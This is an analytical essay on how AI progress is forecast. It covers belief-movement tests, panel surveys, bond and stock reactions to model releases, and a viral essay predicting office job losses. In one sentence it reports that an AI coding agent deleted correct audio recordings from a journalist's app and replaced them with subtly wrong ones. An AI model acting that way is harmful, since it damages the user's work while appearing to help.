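Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. A forecast of 60%, for example, can't be more than 60 points out. Revenue has no such limit. Benchmark forecasters also get a score from almost every new model, whereas AI companies publish their revenue irregularly, and AI Digest's starting revenue figure was four months old.

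Outcomes other than benchmark scores also depend on more people. A company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, but its revenue also depends on customers, prices and competitors, and public concern depends on what else is in the news. To forecast OpenAI's danger ratings, respondents had to guess both how capable its models would be and how the company would choose to classify them.

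Forecasts about the industry go wrong in similar ways. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It marks only one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts two hits, three misses and five partial successes among its ten 2025 forecasts of named events and thresholds. These forecasters graded their own predictions, which they probably chose to be interesting, so their success rates are not comparable with those for benchmark forecasts.

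Some evidence suggests that benchmarks are easier to forecast than revenue, but it is limited. *AI 2027* was more accurate on OpenAI's revenue than on SWE-bench Verified, and the 2021 forecasts for MATH were as inaccurate as any revenue forecast since.

### What would count as moving too much?

A forecaster can be accurate on average and still change her forecast too much with each piece of news. We can check for this without knowing how much the news should have changed the forecast. If a rational forecaster expected next month's forecast to be higher than today's, she would already have raised today's, so her future changes should average zero.

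Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely. A forecaster at 30% might have a 90% chance of rising to 32% and a 10% chance of falling to 12%. Her forecast will probably rise, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 30%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this rule into a test for questions with a yes-or-no answer. They use two quantities:

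movement = the sum of the squared changes in the forecast

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gives. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when she is sure. They show that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty. Once the answer is known, no uncertainty remains, so her total movement should on average equal the uncertainty in her first forecast.

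For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads is 25% beforehand, so the forecast's movement should average 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875.

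The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecast goes from p to q, then

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's next forecast, q, equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a forecast moves a little towards 50% and negative when it moves away. The test therefore detects people whose forecasts keep moving back towards 50% after they seem to have learned something.

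### Why one sequence proves nothing

Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that AI will pass a certain test by the end of next year. She starts at 20%, goes to 45% after an impressive release, falls to 25% after a disappointing one, and rises to 50% after a third.

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.16 |
| 45% | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.1875 |
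| 50% | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Her movement is 0.165, which is already slightly more than it should be on average over the whole life of the question. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.25, so the reduction is −0.09.

Each change may still have been right, because the equality holds only on average over many questions. On any single question, the news may happen to point first one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in one sequence of forecasts. For a forecast that starts at 20%, their formula gives a limit of about 2.2, which a rational forecaster would exceed less than 5% of the time. Reaching it would take about 35 swings of 25 points. The formula is conservative, so the true limit is probably lower, but three swings are still far below it.

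Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 when testing many questions together, which takes 300 changes of 10 points each. Ryan Greenblatt changed his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 twice, from about 25% to 15% and then back to perhaps 26%. Those changes add up to a movement of only 0.022, compared with an average of about 0.19 over the life of such a question, so his forecast has hardly moved by this measure.

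Most published timelines can't be tested this way because they give a date instead of a probability. Whether a ten-year change in a date is large depends on how uncertain the forecaster was, which the date alone doesn't show. Such a change would be ordinary for a forecaster who thought AGI might take centuries, but remarkable for one who was sure it would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so moving a lot seems to be a personal habit. In a large sports betting market, movement was about right once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. If AI forecasters resemble the geopolitical ones, they overreact modestly.

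### Slow updating

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Forecasters might therefore overreact to a routine model release, which is weak evidence about the pace of AI, and underreact to a jump on MATH from 7% to 50%, which is strong evidence. The Hypermind forecasters had seen that jump when they set their low MMLU forecast for 2023.

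A long run of changes in the same direction is one sign of slow updating. If someone goes from 20% to 45% in five equal steps, and each step was predictable from the one before, she should have moved faster. The movement test is bad at detecting this. Her movement is 0.0125 and her uncertainty rises by 0.0875, so by this test she moved too much. If she had gone from 55% to 80% in five equal steps instead, her uncertainty would have fallen by 0.0875, and by the same test she would have moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin say other tests suit such cases better, such as checking whether one change predicts the next.

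Even a long run of forecast changes in the same direction can be rational. The chance that AI will pass a test by a fixed deadline should fall a little every month that it doesn't pass, and these small falls are balanced by the chance of a single jump to 100% if it does. Similarly, forecast dates for AGI drift later as time passes without AGI.

OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was open, which allows a rough comparison of forecasts made before and after the news. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it, so forecasts overshot slightly but became much more accurate. Part of the overshoot may have come from the announcement itself, because OpenAI reported a score of about 24% for o3, while the best score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%. Mostly different people answered before and after, so the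 comparison does not test how individuals change their minds.

The scored forecasts suggest slow updating more than wild swings, at least among broad panels. Over more than four years, Hypermind's forecasters, the tournament's participants and the institute's later panel all underestimated language models' scores. These were different people, but the same rapid progress caused many of their errors, so the errors are weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. Still, each new group could have read about the previous group's mistakes, and at least one tournament participant did. He cited the MATH result from Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again, yet the superforecasters still gave the eventual MATH score less than a one in ten chance in their final forecasts.

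## Do the public and investors revise their expectations as experts do?

Each of those contests and surveys recruited mostly new people, so comparing them can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute can track such changes through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same people answer some of the same questions more than once. The institute started the panel in June 2025 with more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. It weights the public's answers to match the national population, but many of these people had been especially engaged in its earlier research, so they may follow AI news more closely than most Americans do.

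### The same people, nine months apart

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how much AI will affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each person assigned probabilities to the levels, and their expected level is the average weighted by those probabilities. The institute repeated the question in the spring of 2026, and also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

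| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change | Median date for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 2028 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | 2037 |

Experts, superforecasters and the public all revised their expectations in the same direction, but the public hardly changed theirs. Superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the gap between the public and the experts widened from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

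These changes are small for a period in which many commentators described a general change of mind about AI. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. That is about 40 people who became much more impressed with AI's prospects and about 29 who became much less impressed. A journalist could have written a convincing article about either group. Some of these people may not have changed their minds at all, since anyone who answers a hard question twice, nine months apart, will answer it a little differently.

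The change looks larger when we count only the level each person thinks most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" (level 8) rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026. But someone who gives level 7 a 40% chance and level 8 a 38% chance can change her most likely level by moving just two percentage points from level 7 to level 8, which raises her expected level by only 0.02.

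Two readings can also miss a swing between them. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved a year later between summer 2025 and January 2026, then about a year and a half earlier by April. Someone who asked him only in the summer and in April would have recorded a change of about six months and missed both larger moves. The panel's first reading came around the time of GPT-5 and its second after programmers had become enthusiastic about coding agents, so a temporary loss of confidence in between would not show up.

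### Where the public and the experts part

The public expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did and nine years later than the superforecasters did. But the three groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, with median forecasts between 3 and 3.5 hours.

The public therefore expected the record to double from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months, and then to take another decade to reach 8 hours, or about seven years per doubling. For experts, the later doublings would take nearly three years each, and for superforecasters about 15 months. These rates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions. All three groups expected progress to slow after 2026, as people in experiments do when they extend a steep trend, but the public expected by far the sharpest slowdown.

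On some questions, the public's dates are no later than the researchers'. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI would be able to have experiences such as pleasure or pain. Among those asked to name a year by which this was 50% likely, the median was 2050 in both groups. For a 90% chance, the public's median was 2075 and the researchers' was 2100. Respondents to these versions could not answer "never", which may have made the dates too early. When asked separately, the public gave a 25% chance that it would never happen and the researchers 10%. Still, the agreement on 2050 suggests that the public's later dates for software tasks come at least partly from the tasks themselves, or from what each group knows about them, and not only from general caution about AI.

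People can also expect rapid change without welcoming it. In the panel, 42% of the public thought AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

### Does the public judge AI by old versions?

People who work in AI often say the public is cautious because most people have tried only a free or outdated product. This is plausible because the quick version of a model can be about a year behind the full one, as GPT-5.5 Instant was.

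But a person whose picture of AI is one year old, and who otherwise reasons as experts do, should give dates about one year later than theirs, whereas the gap for eight-hour tasks is seven years. The public's forecast for the end of 2026 also fits this explanation poorly, because people who badly underrated current models should have given a much lower figure than the experts did. Old products could still affect forecasts in another way. Someone who has used the same free chatbot for two years without noticing any improvement might conclude that progress is slow, which would push back their forecasts for distant milestones far more than for near ones.

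If people who pay for advanced AI tools expect faster progress, that alone won't show that the tools changed their minds, because enthusiasts are more likely to pay in the first place. To test whether the tools change forecasts, a researcher could give paid access to a random half of a group and ask everyone for forecasts before and after. Using a tool doesn't always correct beliefs about it. In the METR trial, experienced programmers who had used AI on real work still believed it had saved them time, when their own logs showed a loss.

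### A predicted share is not a probability

The institute at first misreported the panel's most quoted result. It had described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030. But it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match. titotal shows in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* why the answers to these two questions can differ widely.

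Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the share is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20% = 37.5%

This is her best answer because the institute scores her by the square of her error. If it used the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Both figures differ from her 25%.

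Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The answers probably mix probabilities with predicted shares, and nobody can separate them. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's future opinion, saying that this can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also said its main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal accepted that the error does not undermine the rest of the report. A better design, which titotal recommends, would ask for the probability directly and add a second question that can be scored.

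One commenter complained instead that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which Metaculus forecasters did not expect until 2032. Someone who expected less progress than this scenario describes still had to choose one of the three, so a vote for "slow" could mean anything from steady progress to almost none.

Both problems matter a great deal for single figures, but less for changes over time, provided that people read the same words the same way in both rounds. The panel's date for AGI needs similar care because it is conditional. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of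 the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen puts the overall 50% date at roughly 2057.

### How an event study works

Investors back their expectations with money and can change them within seconds, so prices might show a reaction that surveys miss. Economists look for one with an event study, which compares how prices moved around certain dates with how they would normally have moved. For a share, the usual measure is the abnormal return:

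abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market that day

Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. If it falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −6% + 1.2% = −4.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these daily figures over a few days around the event.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied the idea to US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. A company's share price can rise on AI news just because investors expect that company to profit. Government bonds have no direct connection to AI, so a change in their prices after AI news would suggest that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it is repaid, so yields fall when prices rise.

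In simple economic models, the long-term interest rate after inflation is roughly

r = δ + γg + p − u

Here δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome that makes savings pointless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, is p, and u is an allowance for uncertainty. People who expect to become rich or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. On this account, a release that makes powerful AI seem closer should raise yields, unless it also makes the future seem much more uncertain.

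### Yields fell

The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Sixteen of the dates were in 2025, so many trading days fell close to several releases. The researchers used a regression to divide each day's change in yield among the releases around it. They then repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates, keeping the same number in each year, to see how often chance would produce a change as large.

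They also sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median forecast for the first general AI system moved earlier or later around the release date. It moved earlier for 17 of the 30 dates and later for the other 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many kinds of bond at once.

| Trading days on each side of the release | All 30 releases | Forecast moved earlier (17) | Forecast moved later (13) |
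|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| 30 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |

So yields fell mainly around the releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner. A clear result in only one group of releases does not prove that the groups differ, but a more direct test supports the link. Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall more around releases that brought the Metaculus date forward more, with a correlation of about 0.5 for ten-year bonds. Over the longer window the correlation was only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

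With so few events, there is a serious risk that other news affected the result. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any single date made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. The pattern held up with controls for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. Oddly, yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside testers sometimes get a model early, but METR received GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. To explain the timing, testers would need access earlier than that, or rumours would have to be well informed.

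An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, described by MIT Sloan, covered 15 release dates, all in 2023 and 2024. The pattern held when the sample doubled, which is some reassurance that it was not a fluke of those two years.

### Good news or bad?

In the simple model, falling yields mean that investors came to expect less growth or to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. With γ set to 2, the average release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be 1.47 points for growth or 2.93 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI made investors expect so much less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi treat the size of these figures as a reason to consider other explanations.

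Several economists have proposed ways in which good news about AI could lower yields:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while others expect lower wages. If the second group buys most of the safe bonds, its members will save more and push yields down.
- Wealthy people save more of what they gain, so a boom in AI shares may leave more money looking for a safe home.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

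Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue for the last of these. Tax revenue rises and falls with the economy, but most government spending doesn't. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. They calculate that growth 0.1 percentage points faster would lower yields by 70 to 100 basis points if markets fully allowed for it. To explain the 9-basis-point fall they cite for ten-year bonds, investors would then need to raise their growth forecast by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per release, which is much easier to believe than a large fall in that forecast.

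However, if US debt had come to seem safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen too. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. But it is an imperfect guide to the very long-term finances that Kung, Lustig and Paron have in mind, so their explanation remains possible.

None of these accounts explains why yields didn't rise when a release disappointed forecasters. Perhaps few releases were really bad news. Metaculus forecasters also estimate the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 "bad" releases, and by 1.3 points around the 17 "good" ones. Almost all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast settled above 95%.

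### Open models point the other way

Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, and covers 24 closed and 23 open releases in total.

| 15 trading days after release | 30-year government bond | 30-year inflation-protected bond |
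|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Down 13–18 basis points | Down 7–10 |
| Open models | Up 11–15 | Up 7–9 |

Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The evidence for a rise after open releases was weaker than the evidence for a fall after closed ones, and in some tests the rise could have been due to chance. But the difference between open and closed releases was consistently large.

Open and closed models use similar technology, and AGI forecasts shifted similarly around releases of both. If bond investors were simply revising their own dates for powerful AI, yields should have moved in the same direction for both. Björkegren also found no consistent difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back, or between stronger and weaker models. This weakens the claim that bond markets follow AI forecasts. It may not contradict the earlier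 result for closed models, though, because his estimates for the combination of the two factors are too imprecise to tell.

He suggests that open models might lead many more firms to borrow and invest, or might spread the gains more widely. Either could be right, or the timing could be a coincidence. Bond investors seem to have reacted to something around the releases of closed models, but it is much less certain that they had come to believe AI was advancing faster.

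### Shares

The evidence from share prices is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 index of large US companies nor the chipmaker Nvidia's share price moved unusually around releases, apart from brief periods early in the window. But a reaction may not show up in a broad index, because it includes both companies that gain from AI and companies that lose.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) instead compares US companies with one another, ranking them by how closely their shares had recently followed the use of AI. Over the three trading days centred on a release, the most exposed shares outperformed the least exposed by an average of 1.1 percentage points for 29 releases from leading developers, and 0.3 points for 36 releases from others. This fits the idea that investors respond more to frontier releases. But the paper dates DeepSeek R1 to 27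 January 2025, when the American market reacted, rather than to its release a week earlier. Choosing a date because prices moved that day guarantees a large movement, whatever caused it.

DeepSeek R1 shows why it is hard to choose when to measure investors' reactions. It came out on 20 January, but according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on its popularity had circulated. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. A three-day window around the release would have missed nearly all of this. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out later, prices moved almost at once, and shares in Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer, fell by 35.1%. Investors may have learned from R1 to react faster, but two cases are too few to show this, and there was a lot of other news in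 both periods.

The DeepSeek fall was partly a response to claims that the model had been unusually cheap to train. Investors could believe AI was progressing faster than ever and still sell Nvidia shares if they thought cheaper training meant developers would need fewer chips.

The same distinction matters for the falls in software and technology-services shares in early 2026, as companies began to sell AI agents for business work. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) follows eight vendors that maintain old computer systems, sixteen financial companies that rely on such systems, and seven software or infrastructure companies for comparison. It measures their abnormal returns around several announcements, including one by Anthropic on 27 January about delivering services with AI. The clearest reaction came around 24 February, with the sharpest falls among the vendors whose income depended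 most on slow, expensive modernisation work. The study covers only 31 companies and a few days around each event, so its results can't distinguish a lasting loss of value from a brief panic. But investors mainly sold the companies whose customers might soon need them less, rather than everything connected with software. Selling selectively in this way requires a belief about what agents can already do for a business and hardly any belief about when AGI will arrive.

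## How does a better product become a forecast of job loss?

Investors who sold software shares in early 2026 were reacting to what AI agents could already do for businesses. That February, in *Something Big Is Happening*, Matt Shumer (2026) went much further and warned family and friends outside the industry that AI would do to other office jobs what it had done to his. He runs OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite, and had found that new AI models could do the technical part of his job.

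He posted the essay on 9 February. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported an early count of 33 million views on X, and Losey (2026), in a reply also called *Something Big Is Happening*, put it above 80 million within days. X's counts are not always reliable, as *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) points out, and many people will have scrolled past an essay of nearly 5,000 words. SeanZoR (2026), in a summary of *Something Big Is Happening*, recorded about 107,000 bookmarks at 39.7 million views, or one for every 370 views.

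### The argument in four steps

1. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Shumer could now describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections.
2. AI companies made their models good at coding first because code helps them build better AI. Law, finance, medicine and other office work will follow.
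3. The length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and perhaps every four. AI will therefore work alone for days at a time within a year, weeks within two years and months within three.
4. People in other professions will see AI do their jobs better than they do within one to five years, or sooner. AI improves at all office work at once, so people who lose their jobs will have no safe occupation to move into.

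Shumer's account of his own work has the most support. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) reports that other software engineers had a similar shock after the two releases. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, agreed that something had changed. His *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* calls the essay "weaponized hype", but it also quotes a skilled programmer who could now describe a job and leave the AI to do it. The programmer added that this worked only "sometimes", whereas Shumer found the results "usually perfect". Marcus also mentions that Claude Code deleted correct recordings of English sounds from the journalist Kelsey Piper's app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

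The essay gives much less evidence about other professions. Its main evidence comes from the managing partner of a large law firm, who told Shumer that using AI was like having a team of associates on call and that it got much better every couple of months. Partners who contact an AI entrepreneur for advice are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most lawyers. The essay also quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", but that is evidence about AI development and provides little evidence about law.

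The trend comes from METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Shumer cited, had reached a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The table projects that figure forward at both of his rates.

| Time after Opus 4.5's release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 16 hours | 39 hours |
| Two years | 52 hours | 310 hours |
| Three years | 170 hours | 2,470 hours |

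A working month is about 170 hours, so "days, weeks, months" follows even from the slower rate. Both rates are within the range of published estimates. Shumer is less careful about his starting point. According to SeanZoR's summary, he put the horizon a year earlier at about ten minutes, which would mean it doubled at least every two and a half months, faster than either rate he cites.

Marcus objects that these horizons require only 50% success and come from coding tasks. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the success rate matters a great deal to employers. But requiring a higher success rate delays the trend without stopping it. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, or less. The 80% horizon would take a little over nine months to grow fivefold at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. A firm that needs 99% success would have to wait much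 longer.

The conclusion about jobs depends mostly on other people's forecasts, above all one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The shortened version that Fortune published two days later, Shumer (2026), *Something big is happening in AI*, also mentions that software shares had lost $1 trillion in value in a week. That adds little independent evidence for the forecasts, because investors were reacting to the same products and predictions. Evans (2026), a technology newsletter, described investors moving from one industry to the next that month, selling whatever AI might threaten.

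### The best case for the argument

The argument can hold even if the claims about coding are greatly exaggerated. Agents may still make mistakes, and Shumer may get better results than most users. A law firm that already checks its junior lawyers' drafts could still hire fewer junior lawyers once AI writes drafts of about the same quality for much less money, even if AI can't do anyone's whole job.

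AI also seems to be improving at other office work. In *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, Kahn (2026) disagrees with Shumer but reports that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from law to manufacturing. That fits the general pattern of benchmark scores rising together.

Early users' enthusiasm has sometimes reflected a real change that others recognized only later. Shumer compares his readers to people in February 2020 who thought the talk of a virus was overblown. In December 2025, programmers noticed that coding agents worked, and forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt shortened their timelines only afterwards.

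Their reports are most reliable about the work they do themselves, though even there they can be wrong about the size of the benefit, as METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers showed. The comparison with Covid also picks a case where the early alarm was justified, and a fair test would count false alarms too. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* offers two candidates: self-driving cars, which were supposed to be everywhere by now, and radiology, where people have expected AI to replace doctors for nearly a decade while the number of radiologists has grown. AI also differs from a virus in that companies have to decide to use it.

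### Is coding a good guide to other office work?

Kahn's main objection is that code is unusually easy to check, both for the agent that writes it and for the company that trains the agent. Legal arguments and treatment plans have no similarly easy check, so the companies pay lawyers and doctors to judge them, which is slow and expensive. In Greenblatt's experiments, agents accomplished far more on easily checked programming than on AI research, which is consistent with Kahn's objection.

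Kahn makes a weaker argument from GDPval's grading. Human experts agreed with one another about the AI's work only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He infers that an automatic check might be wrong in a third of cases, which few companies could accept. But when an AI's work and a professional's are about equally good, graders will often disagree about which is better even if both are fine. These percentages don't measure how often the work contains a serious mistake, which is what a firm wants to know before it sends a contract to a client.

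He is more persuasive about human reviewers. As AI makes fewer mistakes, the people who check its work become less attentive, and the remaining mistakes are harder to spot because the text around them looks polished. A company may therefore still need to pay for careful checking once the AI is good.

Completing tasks is also only part of a job. *Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* gives the example of reviewing a contract, which requires the lawyer to understand what the client is trying to achieve. Someone also has to accept legal responsibility, change how the office works and persuade nervous customers. Kahn notices that the most enthusiastic users of coding agents tend to work alone or at young AI companies. Unlike banks, they have no old computer systems to connect and few compliance rules.

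Shumer partly concedes this. He wrote that the disruption would "take some time to ripple through the economy", and he expects licensed and heavily regulated work to change more slowly. The disagreement is about how long adoption takes. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer who thinks AI is moving "insanely fast", still expects the consequences to take far longer than the essay implies, based on how new technology usually spreads.

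Shumer also makes money from AI. A journalist quoted by Mediaite mocked him as a "guy who sells AI tools" while telling people that paying for AI tools is the only way out. Marcus adds that others could not reproduce the results Shumer claimed for an earlier model of his own. According to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M view AI essay* (2026), he used Claude to help write the essay. These are good reasons to want independent evidence. Some exists for coding, as Marcus's concession shows, but for accounting or medicine the reader mostly has to trust Shumer.

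### From tasks to jobs

To see what the argument implies for employment, it helps to put numbers on the steps between a better model and a smaller workforce:

fall in labour demand = *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do, *b* is the share of firms that adopt it, and *c* is the share of the saved time that firms turn into fewer paid hours instead of more or better work. If AI can do 60% of the tasks, 40% of firms adopt it, and those firms turn half the saved time into fewer paid hours, labour demand falls by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%, not counting any growth in demand for the product.

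| Change to the example | Fall in labour demand |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| AI can do 30% of the tasks | 6% |
| AI can do 90% of the tasks | 18% |
| 10% of firms adopt it | 3% |
| 80% of firms adopt it | 24% |
| A quarter of the time saved becomes fewer hours | 6% |
| All of the time saved becomes fewer hours | 24% |
| All three figures are half as large | 1.5% |
| All three figures are 80% | 51% |

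A new model directly changes only *a*. Someone who sees *a* go from 30% to 60% and assumes that jobs will disappear in the same proportion implicitly sets *b* and *c* to 100%.

The formula treats all tasks as equally long, all firms as equally large and AI's work as needing no human time. Kahn's point about checking reduces the forecast job loss. If checking an AI's work takes a third as long as doing the task, the 60% saving shrinks to 40% and labour demand falls by 8% instead of 12%. The formula can also understate the fall, because firms that don't use AI will cut jobs too if they lose customers to firms that do.

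People may buy more of the product as it gets cheaper. *Something Big Is Happening, And Something Big Is Missing* (2026) argues that Shumer repeats an old mistake by counting the jobs a technology removes but ignoring this growth in demand. In the example, customers would have to buy about 14% more to restore employment, because 0.88 × 1.14 is roughly 1. If wages are the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 12%. If wages are only half the cost, the price falls by 6%, but customers still have to buy 14% more.

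Cheaper software might well attract that many new buyers. Cheaper tax returns probably wouldn't, because most people need only one a year. Kahn mentions, among the replies to Shumer, the historical claim that new technology eventually creates more jobs than it destroys. That could be true even if several bad years come first. Shumer answers that AI will be able to do the new office jobs too. If so, growing demand would create work mostly for AI rather than for people.

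If a tenth of the workforce leaves every year, firms can respond to a 12% fall in labour demand by hiring nobody for a little over a year, without dismissing anyone. Experienced workers might hardly notice, while new graduates would find almost no openings. A forecast of a steep fall in entry-level jobs can therefore describe the same change as a forecast of a much smaller fall in total employment.

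### What company heads predicted

Amodei made his best-known forecast in May 2025, nine months before Shumer's essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarised an interview in which he said that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. The wording is Axios', so Amodei may have phrased it differently.

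The forecast became firmer as others repeated it. Shumer wrote that AI "will eliminate 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs", and Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, used "would". Something with a 25% chance of happening deserves serious preparation, but saying it could happen is a very different forecast from saying it will. Shumer's timing, however, became less firm between versions of his essay. In the original, he wrote of the one-to-five-year range that "less" is more likely, a passage Kahn quotes, while the version in Fortune predicts only more disruption "soon".

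In the formula, losing half of entry-level jobs requires *a*, *b* and *c* to average nearly 80%. If adoption stays at 40%, even an AI that does every task can't remove half the jobs, unless firms without AI lose business to firms that use it. For Amodei's forecast to come true, therefore, AI must get much better and firms must change much faster than Kahn or Siegler expects.

The two parts of Amodei's forecast are also consistent only at the low end of his unemployment range. If unemployment starts at 4% and everyone who loses a job keeps looking without finding another, reaching 10% would take job losses equal to 6% of the labour force. For half of entry-level office jobs to account for those losses, such jobs would have to make up at least 12% of the labour force. For unemployment to reach 20%, they would have to make up at least 32%, which seems far too high. The upper end must therefore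 include job losses among senior staff or in other kinds of work.

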